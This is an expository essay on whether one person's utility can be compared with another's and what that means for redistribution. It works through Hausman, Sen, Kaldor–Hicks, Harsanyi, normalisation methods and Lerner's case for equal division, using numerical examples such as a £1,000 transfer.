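Suppose utility measures only how far the world matches a person's preferences, whatever the person feels. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that if these utilities are ordinal, we can hardly compare them at all. Ira and Jill each rank every situation they can conceive of. To say that Jill is better off, we would have to say that her situation stands higher in her ranking than Ira's does in his. Counting the alternatives above and below each situation doesn't settle this, because the count depends on how finely we divide the alternatives. If gambles count as alternatives, there are infinitely many both above and below. We can identify the top and bottom of each ranking, but we cannot compare positions in between.

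Kenneth Arrow suggested asking whether it is better to be Jill in her situation, with her tastes, or Ira in his. Hausman asks whose preference would answer this. A bystander might prefer to be Jill because she is nobler, but being nobler does not make her better off. If the bystander prefers to be Jill because she seems better off, they have already made the comparison, so the preference cannot be the basis for it.

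Cardinal utilities help only if each person's scale has a top and a bottom. Hausman thinks the only correct method is then to treat the distance from bottom to top as the same for everyone. But under this method, someone who is good at imagining bliss counts as worse off, because her actual life falls further short of the best alternative she can imagine. Hausman concludes that wellbeing does not consist in the satisfaction of preferences. People do compare each other's wellbeing in ordinary life, but he sees little reason to think they are comparing how well each person's preferences are satisfied.

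Hausman's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to redistribute in order to satisfy more preferences. It does not apply to Pigou's version of the case, because by "utility" he meant satisfaction. He complained in 1951 that some economists used the word both for satisfaction and for the strength of a desire, although people sometimes desire things that then disappoint them. A defender of redistribution who follows Pigou can accept what Hausman says about rankings, but then people's choices are only indirect evidence of how much satisfaction they get.

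### How much comparison the argument needs

Robbins asked for proof that people have equal capacities for satisfaction. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, showed in 1970 that comparing totals often requires much less. His example was Nero, who supposedly enjoyed himself while Rome burned. We can say that the fire lowered the Romans' total welfare without knowing exactly how to weigh Nero's delight against everyone else's suffering, as long as we can rule out any weighting that would make his delight count for more.

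Sen called this partial comparability. In words that Drakopoulos quotes, he wanted "neither Pigovian precision, nor Robbinsonian rejection". We start with all the exchange rates between people's units of satisfaction that we cannot rule out. If a change raises total satisfaction at every one of these rates, we can say that it raises the total. If it raises the total at some rates and lowers it at others, we reach no verdict.

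In the £1,000 example, the total rises as long as the richer person's unit, b₂, is less than about 9.7 times the poorer person's, b₁. Suppose we know only that the ratio of b₂ to b₁ is between one third and three. Even at three, with b₁ set to 1, the total rises by 0.0338, so we can be sure that it rises without knowing the exact ratio.

When two people's incomes are closer together, we need to compare their satisfaction more precisely. Moving the same £1,000 from someone with £60,000 to someone with £40,000 raises the total only if the richer person's units count less than about 1.5 times as much as the poorer person's. If we knew only that this ratio was between one third and three, we could not tell whether the transfer helps.

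The width of the range also determines how far redistribution can go before the answer becomes uncertain. On the logarithmic curve, moving one more pound raises the total as long as the ratio of the two incomes exceeds b₂/b₁. For the two people with £220,000 between them, the stopping points are as follows.

| Highest ratio of b₂ to b₁ that we cannot rule out | Richer person's income when certainty ends | Poorer person's income |
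|---|---|---|
| 1 | £110,000 | £110,000 |
| 2 | £146,700 | £73,300 |
| 3 | £165,000 | £55,000 |
| 5 | £183,300 | £36,700 |
| 10 | £200,000 (no transfer) | £20,000 |

These figures also depend on the curve. The break-even ratio for the £1,000 transfer is about 3.1 at η = 0.5 and 95 at η = 2.

Sen's method does not determine which exchange rates to rule out, and Robbins could call any particular range a convention. But under this method, defenders of the £1,000 transfer no longer have to show that the two people have equal capacities, only that the richer one's is not nearly ten times greater. The evidence from behaviour and biology is much better suited to showing that.

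### Doing without comparisons

If we allow any exchange rate between one person's satisfaction and another's, then any loss, however small, might outweigh all the gains. We can then approve only changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off, which is the Pareto criterion. This criterion gives no reason to support or oppose the £1,000 transfer, because the richer person loses and the poorer person gains. As long as both people prefer more money to less, it ranks no division of their £220,000 above any other, even one that leaves one of them with nothing.

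Since almost every policy harms somebody, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a wider test in 1939. According to Scarantino, both had belonged to Robbins's circle at the London School of Economics, and they wanted a way to judge policies that his objection would not undermine. A policy passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation. Kaldor considered whether they should pay a political question that economists, as economists, could hardly answer.

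When a policy only transfers money, the Kaldor–Hicks test in effect counts every pound equally. The person who receives the £1,000 would have to return all of it to compensate the giver, which would leave nobody better off, so the transfer fails the test. A policy that took £1,000 from the poorer person and gave the richer one £1,001 would pass.

If we treat this as a judgement about utility, it implies a definite exchange rate. On the logarithmic curve, an extra pound is worth b₁/20,000 to the poorer person and b₂/200,000 to the richer. These are equal only if b₂ is ten times b₁, the factor that Robbins's visitor claimed for his caste. Kaldor and Hicks did not believe this, and their defenders can say that the test concerns efficiency, not utility. Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism, with the potentially left-wing bits stripped out* (2015) points out, in discussing Bentham, that money cannot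 directly measure utility if marginal utility diminishes.

I. M. D. Little objected in 1950 that economists who recommend a policy because it passes the compensation test have already judged that such policies are desirable. Kaldor and Hicks had avoided comparisons between people but not value judgements. Scarantino thinks Robbins helped to mislead them by blurring the two.

Scitovsky had found another flaw in 1941. Suppose Clare has two loaves of bread and Dan has one packet of tea. A policy would leave Clare with one loaf and Dan with two packets. Dan gains and could give Clare one packet. She would then have a loaf and a packet, which she prefers to two loaves, and Dan would still have the one packet he started with. The policy therefore passes the test, but so does reversing it. Clare would get her second loaf back and could give it to Dan, who prefers a loaf and a packet to two packets.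 She would still have one loaf, as she did under the policy. Paul Samuelson showed in 1950 that tests of this kind can rank policies only in special cases, and Robbins later called the effort put into them largely wasted.

### A dispute among free-market economists

In May 2015 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can build and sustain a political community on the idea of redistributing wealth to exploit differences in its marginal utility. David Henderson, in a post on Econlib, agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. He wrote that one of the things economists are most sure of is that utility cannot be compared between people. He argued that utility is only a ranking, so there are no differences in it to measure, any more than there is a measurable difference between first and fourth place.

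David Friedman, another free-market economist, replied that von Neumann had already shown how to measure the size of one person's utility. In a follow-up discussion on Econlib, he compared utility scales to temperature scales. He granted that von Neumann's method does not make utility comparable between people, but he doubted that anyone, including Henderson, really believed such comparisons were impossible. He asked whether Henderson could seriously doubt that a pinprick would be less bad for Friedman than death by torture would be for Henderson. He also asked why people give to a poor man and not to a random billionaire.

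Robert Murphy, an Austrian economist who sided with Henderson, answered on Econlib that he accepted the comparison for pain but considered it nonsense for disutility, as economists use that term in the theory of consumer choice. He thought it was like asking whether a colour is saltier than someone's height. In *Cardinal vs. Ordinal Utility* (2015), on Murphy's blog Consulting by RPM, a reader reminded him that his textbook had allowed that neuroscientists might one day find one person to be three times more satisfied than another.

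Murphy is right that economists cannot use diminishing marginal utility from the theory of what people buy to justify a tax, as Robbins had said before him. But in his answer Murphy concedes most of what Bentham and Pigou needed, because their argument was about feelings. Another participant, who also denied that utility is comparable, went further and wrote that a poor person usually gets more happiness, pleasure or relief from an extra dollar than a rich one does. Murphy later defended ordinal utility against Friedman again in Mises Wire's *Why Austrians Stress Ordinal Utility*. Friedman (2022) wrote in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility* that reading Murphy's case had convinced him that the cardinal approach was better.

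Several readers gave a different reply to Friedman's point about charity. They argued that someone who gives up a bus seat to an old lady shows only that she prefers the old lady to sit. That may be all her choice reveals, but it doesn't explain why she has that preference. The obvious explanation is that she thinks the old lady needs the seat more.

Henderson opposed taking money from the rich to give to the poor, but he insisted that his objection to comparing people's satisfaction was purely technical. If such comparisons are impossible, he told a reader, nobody can say whether redistribution raises total utility, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. His objection would therefore remove one argument for redistribution without providing one against it.

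Scott Sumner, who calls himself a pragmatic libertarian, joined in on Econlib that June, arguing that anyone who defends a policy by its effects on wellbeing has to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. As an example, he wrote that almost all well-informed people would like to end American sugar subsidies, although wealthy sugar producers might conceivably get amazing happiness from them. Sumner guessed that losing half of one's wealth is about equally disappointing at $10 billion and at $10,000, which matches Bernoulli's curve. He favoured tax rates of up to perhaps 80 percent on the highest consumption.

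A reader objected that wanting to compare people's satisfaction did not make it possible. The reader asked whether Sumner could confidently judge it better for 50 men to have an extra beer every week for life than for one girl to train as an Olympic gymnast. Sumner said he could not. On Sen's account he did not need to, because a person can be unsure about that case and still be sure that $1,000 matters more to a poor worker than to a billionaire.

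## Ways to put different people's utilities on one scale

To add two people's utilities, we need a ratio between their units, which was b₂/b₁ in the £1,000 example. Most methods for choosing this ratio start from von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so "utility" in this section means a number derived from a person's preferences, except where a method deals with wellbeing directly.

### Arrow's theorem and what comparisons add

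In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow showed the limits of combining people's preferences without a common scale. He looked for a rule to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent social ranking. The rule had to place x above y whenever everyone preferred x, and its ranking of x and y could depend only on how people ranked those two. Arrow proved that every such rule makes one person a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others want. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen points out that Arrow had ruled out comparisons between people from the start, following the 1940s consensus that they were meaningless.

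Giving each person their own cardinal scale does not remove the problem. When the rule ranks two options, it can use only each person's utilities for those two options. Each scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so we can rescale any two different numbers into any other two in the same order, such as 3 and 5 into 0 and 1,000. The rule can therefore use only the order of the two numbers, as in Arrow's original problem.

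d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which rules become possible as comparisons are added. They defined each kind of comparison by an invariance condition, which lists the changes to people's utilities that must leave the social ranking as it was.

| Permitted change to each person's utility uᵢ | What remains comparable | Resulting rule |
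|---|---|---|
| φᵢ(uᵢ), with a separate increasing function for each person | Nothing between people | Dictatorship |
| aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ, with a separate zero and unit for each person | Nothing between people | Dictatorship |
| φ(uᵢ), with the same increasing function for everyone | Levels: who is better off | Leximin |
| aᵢ + buᵢ, with separate zeros but the same unit | Differences: who gains more | The sum of utilities |

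Leximin ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is and breaks ties by comparing the next worst off. To derive either leximin or the sum, d'Aspremont and Gevers also required the rule to ignore people's names. For leximin, they further required that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence and that the rule not always favor the best off.

If the poorer person in the £1,000 example is also the worse off, the transfer is an improvement under leximin. It would also be an improvement to take £100,000 from the richer person to give the poorer one £1. The argument from diminishing marginal utility requires comparable units of utility, but not comparable levels.

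### Imagining another person's life

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone who cannot use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. He proposed that we answer such questions by estimating

Uᵢ(A) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the person's position, including their income, and Rᵢ is everything about their genes, upbringing and experience that shapes what they get out of it. V stands for the psychological laws that connect the two, which Harsanyi took to be the same for everyone. A rich woman who asks how she would like living on £20,000 has changed only A. To judge how well off a poor man is, she also has to imagine having his tastes and habits.

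If both people have cardinal scales, two matching levels fix the ratio of their units. Suppose we judge that the richer and the poorer person would be equally well off on £20,000 each, but that the richer person on £200,000 is only as well off as the poorer person would be on £63,200. On the logarithmic curve, £63,200 is halfway between £20,000 and £200,000. So b₂ is half of b₁, and the gain from the £1,000 transfer is about 19 times the loss.

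But nobody knows V in any detail. Harsanyi expected us to make significant mistakes, especially about people whose culture and social background differ greatly from our own, as is often the case between rich and poor. He thought we judge ordinary pleasures and misfortunes reasonably well, but might never find out whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

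d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, raises a different problem: each comparison comes from a single observer, and observers can disagree. The economist Elisha Pazner showed that combining their judgements under conditions like Arrow's would again produce a dictator, this time among the observers. This is a serious difficulty if the comparisons are value judgements. If V describes real psychological laws, however, two observers who disagree can look for more evidence.

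### Harsanyi's theorem about gambles

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a reason for adding utilities. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles and the social ranking of gambles all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes that if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, society ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if someone prefers it.

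Suppose option E gives Maya a utility of 1 and Tom 0, option F gives Maya 0 and Tom 1, and option G gives each of them 0.5. Both are indifferent between G and a coin toss between E and F, so society must be indifferent as well. Its utility for G is therefore the average of its utilities for E and F, and it cannot give G extra credit for being equal. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, so social utility must take the form

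W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂,

apart from a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights w₁ and w₂, which do the same work as b₁ and b₂. If we multiply all of Tom's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, nothing changes. The theorem therefore gives a reason for adding utilities but no common scale on which to add them.

Harsanyi also had an argument for equal weights. He imagined an observer who ranks societies as if they had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place, and who would therefore choose the society with the highest average utility. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that this requires no additional ethical postulates. But to take that average, the observer must first compare being Maya, with Maya's tastes, to being Tom, with Tom's tastes, which again requires estimating V.

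Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up the wrong quantity. In a society of people like Ben, who are cautious but get the same wellbeing from every pound, moving £1,000 from rich to poor raises the sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities without changing total wellbeing.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi against Sen and Weymark's objection, which she calls "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity, and several scales fitted the way utilitarians used the word. Harsanyi was therefore free to choose the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. But she accepts that his theorem does not determine the weights given to different people's utilities.

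Her defence is plausible for small differences that nobody can judge by introspection, but less convincing for large ones. When Bentham doubted that vast wealth brings even twice the happiness, he seems to have been describing how rich people feel, regardless of which gambles they would accept. If going from £190,000 to £200,000 really improves Ben's life as much as going from £20,000 to £30,000, choosing a different scale for "well-being" does not make the transfer do more good for people like him.

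### Equal ranges

Relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, then adds the results. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive this method by loosening Arrow's conditions. They use an example of five kindergarten children to show why the conditions should be loosened. Four of the children prefer option x, which would give them 1,001 toys each, to option y, which would give them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness, which y would cure, and under x would die a long and terrifying death. Under Arrow's conditions, a planner choosing between x and y cannot use information about how the children rank other outcomes.

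Peitler and Schlag add four more outcomes, in each of which a different healthy child dies. With these outcomes included, one toy is a tiny part of a healthy child's range, while the sick child stands to lose a large part of theirs. The planner can now see that y is better.

Their method assumes impartiality, meaning that the social ranking stays the same if people swap preferences. Option E is Maya's best and Tom's worst, and option F is the reverse. If Maya and Tom swap preferences, E and F swap roles. Peitler and Schlag show that an impartial planner must then be indifferent between the two options, so the range from Maya's worst option to her best counts exactly as much as Tom's. If Maya feels everything twice as strongly as Tom, the planner cannot take this into account.

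Peitler and Schlag offer two versions, one that normalises over the menu of available options and another that normalises over everything possible in the setting, whether or not it is available now. Under the menu version, a new option can change the result even if nobody chooses it. Suppose Maya and Tom are choosing between P, Q, R and the status quo. If someone then proposes T, which Maya values at 2 on her old scale and Tom at 0, Maya's utilities have to be halved to fit between 0 and 1 again.

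| Option | Maya | Tom | Sum | Product | Maya after T is added | New sum | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | – | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |

P had the highest sum before T became an option. Afterwards it has the lowest sum of P, Q and R, although neither person has changed their mind about any of the three. Multiplying the utilities instead of adding them selects Q both times, because halving Maya's numbers halves every product and so keeps them in the same order. But the ranking by product depends on which outcome counts as zero, so a different status quo could change it.

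Normalising over everything possible avoids the jump, since T would have counted from the start. But someone then has to decide what is possible, and Hausman's objection applies again. A person who can imagine more extreme bliss has a longer scale, so the ordinary events of her life count for less.

People can also gain by lying. If Tom claims before T appears that Q is worth 0.7 to him, Q's total rises to 1.2 and it beats P, which he likes much less. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, notes that no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is immune to lying unless one person dictates the result.

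### Equal variance

If everyone's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a person who loves half the options and hates the other half rates each one 0 or 1. Someone with milder views may love one option, hate another and rate the rest near 0.5. The first person usually has more influence on the total. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose scaling each person's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely values spread around their average, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They worked mainly on a parallel problem, how someone unsure which moral theory is right should weigh what is at stake under each, but they present the method as a solution for people too.

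To apply it to Maya and Tom, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. With P, Q, R and the status quo on the menu, the totals are 2.67 for P, 2.48 for Q and 2.54 for R. Adding T changes them to 1.59, 1.96 and 2.59, so P falls from first to last here as well.

Equal variance has another weakness that equal ranges avoid. Listing the same option twice can change which option wins. Suppose T is unavailable and P is listed twice under different names. Maya's values are now more spread out and Tom's slightly less, so the totals become 2.51 for P and 2.69 for R, and P loses when it would have won if listed once.

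Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour a broad version, which considers all the choices a decision-maker might face and weights them by how likely each is. They show that normalising separately for each choice can produce a cycle, ranking A over B, B over C and C over A. The broad version avoids these cycles, but it makes the ratio between Maya's and Tom's units depend on which choices are likely to come up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues justify equal variance as the method that most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". But giving two people equal influence over decisions does not show that they benefit equally from a pound.

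### Just-noticeable differences

In 1881 Edgeworth suggested using the smallest difference a person can perceive as the common unit of utility. Argenziano and Gilboa developed this idea into a theorem in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016). A person may not taste one extra grain of sugar but can easily taste a hundred, so being indifferent between a and b, and between b and c, does not guarantee being indifferent between a and c, as standard theory assumes. Counting just-noticeable differences gives a nearly unique utility scale for each person. A weak condition on society's preferences then implies that they can be represented by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with each person's weight equal to the inverse of their just-noticeable difference. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), the same two economists argue that data on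 consumer choices are enough to find these weights.

For many physical stimuli, the smallest noticeable change is roughly a fixed percentage of the starting level (Weber's law). Argenziano and Gilboa point out elsewhere that counting every noticeable step as equal then gives a logarithmic scale. If money works the same way and both people notice a 1 percent change in income, the poorer person gains 4.9 steps from the £1,000 transfer and the richer person loses half a step. If the richer person instead notices a 0.1 percent change, she loses 5.0 steps and the total falls slightly.

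The method therefore allows people to differ, and in principle a psychologist could measure the difference. But it is doubtful that sharper discrimination means stronger feeling. d'Aspremont quotes an example from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in which two voters choose between two candidates from a field of a hundred. The first voter cares about a single issue and only divides the hundred into those for it and those against it. The second ranks all hundred in strict order, and the ballot pairs her favourite with her least favourite. She sees 99 steps between them and the first voter sees one, so she gets her way, even though the first voter may care far more about the result.

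Ng replied in 1975 that people's thresholds for various feelings nearly coincide, so they should have similar numbers of noticeable steps. If so, the method usually gives people similar scales, which supports redistribution. d'Aspremont answers that similar thresholds do not explain why a noticeable step should count equally for everyone. Ng would say that a barely perceptible increase in pleasure is the smallest amount of pleasure there is. This argument is more convincing for felt pleasure than for income, because noticing a change in income may show only that someone checks their bank balance.

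### Money as the unit

Money-metric utility measures how well off a person is by the income they would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as satisfied as they are now. If they already face those prices, it equals their income. The £1,000 transfer therefore adds 1,000 to one person's utility and takes 1,000 from the other's, so the total stays the same. Like the Kaldor–Hicks test, this method counts every pound equally. According to Caradonna and Raines, whose own proposal comes next, Paul Samuelson called adding up money metrics to judge welfare a "perversion".

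Economists do something similar when they add up what people are willing to pay, a total they call economic surplus. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of two people bargaining over one item, which the first values at $100 and the second at $50. Giving it to the first produces the larger surplus. But if the first person is a millionaire and the second is poor, the higher valuation may only show that $100 matters less to the millionaire than to the poor person.

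The choice of unit can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose Emma thinks a loaf of bread is worth three packets of tea, and Farid thinks a packet of tea is worth two loaves. One policy gives Emma a loaf and another gives Farid two packets. Emma's policy is worth more when measured in tea (3 packets to Farid's 2), but Farid's is worth more when measured in bread (4 loaves to Emma's 1). Peitler and Schlag use a case of this kind to argue that consumer surplus is not neutral between options.

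Peitler and Schlag also compare consumer surplus with equal ranges in a market where a monopolist can charge students and adults different prices. With separate prices, students pay $20 and adults $35. With a single price, everyone pays $30. The single price produces more consumer surplus, $82,500 against $71,250, because adults gain more dollars than students lose. Equal ranges puts each group's surplus on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the surplus the group would have if the good were free. On that scale, the single price lowers students from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises adults from 0.25 to about 0.33, so separate prices do better if the groups are equally large. Adults could use part of their gain to compensate students, but Peitler and Schlag observe that such payments seldom happen.

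### A virtual commodity as the unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when it is consistent to treat a set of utilities as having a common unit. They start from the case where everyone's utility rises by one whenever they receive one more unit of some good, whatever else they have. That good can serve as a measuring stick. Most preferences are less convenient, so Caradonna and Raines replace the physical good with a "virtual commodity", a family of changes φₜ to the state of society. Making no change corresponds to t = 0, and making a change of size t and then one of size s has the same effect as a change of size t + s. The virtual commodity is a common unit if

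uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every state x and every feasible t.

If two people have logarithmic utility, multiplying both incomes by eᵗ raises each person's utility by exactly t, whatever they earned before. A proportional rise in income therefore gives a common unit for comparing their gains and losses. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who compares utilities only in a common unit, and otherwise meets conditions like Arrow's, must rank states by the sum of the utilities.

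A common unit exists only if, in every state, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. Suppose two people care only about the size of a public park, and one has logarithmic utility and the other square-root utility. Enlarging the park does not raise both utilities at the same rate at every size, so they have no common unit. There is also no common unit if the only possible change is to divide a fixed £220,000 differently between two people, since one person's gain is always the other's loss.

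Often, however, more than one common unit is possible. Suppose incomes can vary freely and each person cares only about their own. Let the poorer person's income be y₁ and the richer person's y₂. If we multiply y₁ by eᵗ and y₂ by e^(t/10), the utilities ln y₁ and 10 ln y₂ both rise by t and so have a common unit. The tenfold claim made by Robbins's visitor therefore passes the test. If we instead add £t to each income, the utilities that share a unit are the incomes themselves. In this setting, any smooth utility curves that rise with income pass the test, so we cannot use it to decide which ratio is right for redistribution, or even whether marginal utility falls.

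The theory is more restrictive for preferences between gambles. If those preferences are diverse enough, only sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, sums of their logarithms and certain combinations of the two have a common unit. If one unit of the virtual commodity moves a fixed amount of probability from the worst prize to the best, everyone's utilities have the same range. Ranking options by the product of utilities is the same as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms. The unit for this ranking scales up the chances of every prize except the worst. So in the case of Maya and Tom, the rule that picked P and the rule that picked Q can both be read as adding utilities in a common unit. Caradonna and Raines write that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical considerations.

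They also show that money metrics can fail the test. In their example, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2 and spend 20, 50 and 80 percent of their income on the first of two goods. A tax on either good raises the same revenue and, at current prices, costs the households the same total amount of money. With a common unit that counts losses as a proportion of income, the tax on the first good does less harm than the tax on the second (0.65 against 0.88). But if we add up money metrics at reference prices where the first good costs twice as much as the second, the tax on the first good does more harm (1.55 against 1.31). No common unit fits these money metrics, so their sum needs some outside ethical justification.

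Caradonna and Raines stress that their theory does not measure felt wellbeing: "we make no claim that comparable profiles reflect the literal felicities experienced". A planner can treat utilities as having a common unit without contradiction even if one person feels ten times as much as another. The theory can therefore give utilitarians something to add up, which Kenneth Arrow complained they lacked, but it does not provide the evidence about satisfaction that Robbins wanted.

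### The £1,000 transfer under each method

The methods give very different results for the same transfer, even if both people have logarithmic utility curves.

| Method | Poorer person's gain relative to richer person's loss |
|---|---|
| Exchange of places | 19 times in the example above, but it depends on the estimate |
| Harsanyi's 1955 theorem | Any ratio, since the weights are open |
| Equal ranges or variance, with only "transfer" and "no transfer" as options | Equal |
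| Equal ranges or variance, with both people facing all incomes from £20,000 to £200,000 | 9.7 times |
| Just-noticeable differences, with both noticing a 1% change | 9.7 times |
| Just-noticeable differences, with the richer person noticing 0.1% | 0.98 times |
| Money-metric utility | Equal |
| Virtual commodity | Any ratio, since many units fit |

If the only options are to make the transfer or not, setting everyone's utility range to 1 makes each person's gain or loss equal to 1. The method then counts how many people prefer each option, so one taxpayer who funds ten recipients is outvoted ten to one, whatever the amounts. When a wide range of incomes is open to both people, the method gives Pigou's result, but only because it has made their utility ranges equal. Someone who already thinks that people should count equally in this sense can reasonably use it, but it is not evidence that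 they have equal capacities for satisfaction. The same applies to equalizing the variance of their utilities.

Only the exchange of places and just-noticeable differences are meant to show whether one person gets more from money than another. Both are unreliable for comparing rich and poor, the people redistribution affects, because they live very differently and may notice different things. This matters less under Sen's partial comparability, because at these incomes a rough estimate that b₂ is well below 9.7 times b₁ is enough.

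When people differ in their capacity for wellbeing, the choice between measuring and normalising affects who gets the money. Suppose an illness halves the wellbeing that a woman gets from any proportional rise in income, and she and a healthy man have £220,000 to share. If we measure their wellbeing and maximise the total, she gets about £73,300 and he gets £146,700. Sen objects that in such cases utilitarianism gives the smaller share to someone who is already disadvantaged. If we instead normalise over the same range of incomes for both, each gets £110,000, but the sum we maximise is no longer their total wellbeing.

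## Equal division when nobody knows who benefits most

If people differ in how much they benefit from money, an unequal division can produce more total wellbeing than an equal one, but only if the larger share goes to the person who benefits more. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner argued that because nobody can tell who that is, the best policy is to divide income equally. He reached this conclusion while accepting that people differ in their capacity for satisfaction, which Edgeworth had used to defend privilege. In this section, "utility" means satisfaction, as it did for Lerner.

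Reviewers disagreed about the argument from the start. James Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof "interesting and elegant". George Stigler (1945), in *The Economics of Control*, a review named after the book, thought it rested on "an obsolete hedonism and a dubious probability theory".

### Dividing £100

Suppose we have £100 to divide between Grace and Hugh. One of them gets a utility of 2√x from £x and the other gets √x, but we do not know which is which.

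| Division | Total if the larger share goes to the 2√x person | Total if it goes to the √x person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 / £50 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| £80 / £20 | 22.4 | 17.9 | 20.1 |

If we knew who had the greater capacity, an 80/20 split in that person's favour would be best, because the last pound would then be worth the same to both. This split raises total utility by 1.1 over equal shares if we pick the right person and lowers it by 3.3 if we pick the wrong one, so at even odds it lowers the expected total. Lerner argued more generally that a move away from equality is as likely to raise the total as to lower it, but that the loss is bigger than the gain.

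If Grace is equally likely to have either utility function, her expected utility from £x is the average of 2√x and √x, which is 1.5√x. The same is true of Hugh. Dividing money between them is therefore like dividing it between two identical people, so diminishing marginal utility favours equal shares. This reasoning works for any number of people and any set of utility curves that flatten as income rises.

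The case for equal division depends on the odds being exactly even. Let p be our confidence that Grace has the greater capacity. The 80/20 split in her favour beats equal shares only if p is above about 74 percent, but a small enough shift towards her raises the expected total whenever p exceeds one half. If x is Grace's share, the expected total is (1 + p)√x + (2 − p)√(100 − x), which is largest when the ratio of her share to Hugh's is ((1 + p)/(2 − p))².

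| Confidence that Grace has the greater capacity | Grace's best share | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £50 | 21.21 |
| 60% | £57 | 21.26 |
| 75% | £66 | 21.51 |
| 90% | £75 | 21.95 |
| 100% | £80 | 22.36 |

A planner who is 60 percent confident about who enjoys money more should move less than £7 away from equality, and can expect this to raise the total by only about 0.2 percent. A hunch therefore justifies only a small departure from equal division.

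### Friedman's version of the proof

In *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, Milton Friedman (1947) objected that Lerner's proof was not rigorous because it appealed to "equal ignorance". He thought a slight change would repair the proof, and he listed five assumptions it needs.

1. One person's satisfaction can be greater or less than another's, and we can add the two together.

2. Each person's satisfaction depends only on their own income.

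3. When incomes are unequal, how much a person receives is statistically independent of their capacity for enjoying it.

4. Each person's marginal utility of income falls as their income rises.

5. The total amount of income does not depend on how the state divides it.

Friedman then sorted people into classes, each containing only people with the same utility curve. Suppose 200 people have the curve 2√x and 200 have √x. Half of each class receives £80 and the other half £20, so both classes average £50. The averages have to match because income is independent of capacity. Friedman allowed redistribution only within classes, because moving money from one class to the other would make income depend on capacity.

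Everyone within a class has the same utility curve, so each transfer from a richer member to a poorer one raises the class's total utility without affecting anyone outside it. Equalising incomes raises average utility from 13.4 to 14.1 in one class and from 6.7 to 7.1 in the other. Since everyone in both classes ends up with £50, nobody has to work out who belongs to which class.

Friedman's first assumption is that comparisons of people's satisfactions have a true answer, and Lerner did not require that anyone be able to find it. The assumption is therefore compatible with Meade's praise of the proof for working even though we cannot directly compare satisfactions. Lerner's argument holds if Robbins meant that such comparisons are unverifiable, but not if he meant that they are meaningless, because there would then be no total to maximise.

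Meade objected mainly to the second assumption. He thought Lerner had treated each consumer as "a separate island of satisfaction", when one man's top hat or diamond ring may cause his neighbours envious pain. Such envy would usually strengthen the case for equality, and Pigou had made a similar argument about the pleasure of being richer than others. Meade noted an exception, since people may enjoy a public figure's display of wealth. Lerner knew the fifth assumption was false and accepted that some equality would have to be given up to preserve incentives.

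The third assumption is the hardest to defend. It replaces a claim about what the planner knows with a claim about the population, which removes Stigler's worry about probability but can be false. Friedman argued that since nobody can measure capacity, any unequal distribution must match incomes to capacities at random. This does not follow, because someone who enjoys money more has a stronger reason to look for a well-paid job, so income and capacity could be correlated even if nobody ever measured capacity. If the richer person had the greater capacity in more than 74 percent of pairs like Grace and Hugh, an 80/20 division that arose in the market would do better than equal shares.

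Rich people have an obvious motive to believe in such a correlation. The political scientist Benjamin Page (1979), in *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality*, thinks the classical utilitarians accepted it without much evidence. It was comforting to suppose that only the wealthy could appreciate an elegant old sherry, though anyone with time and opportunity might learn to enjoy it. Page also points out that if the state rewarded sensitivity, people would have a reason to fake it.

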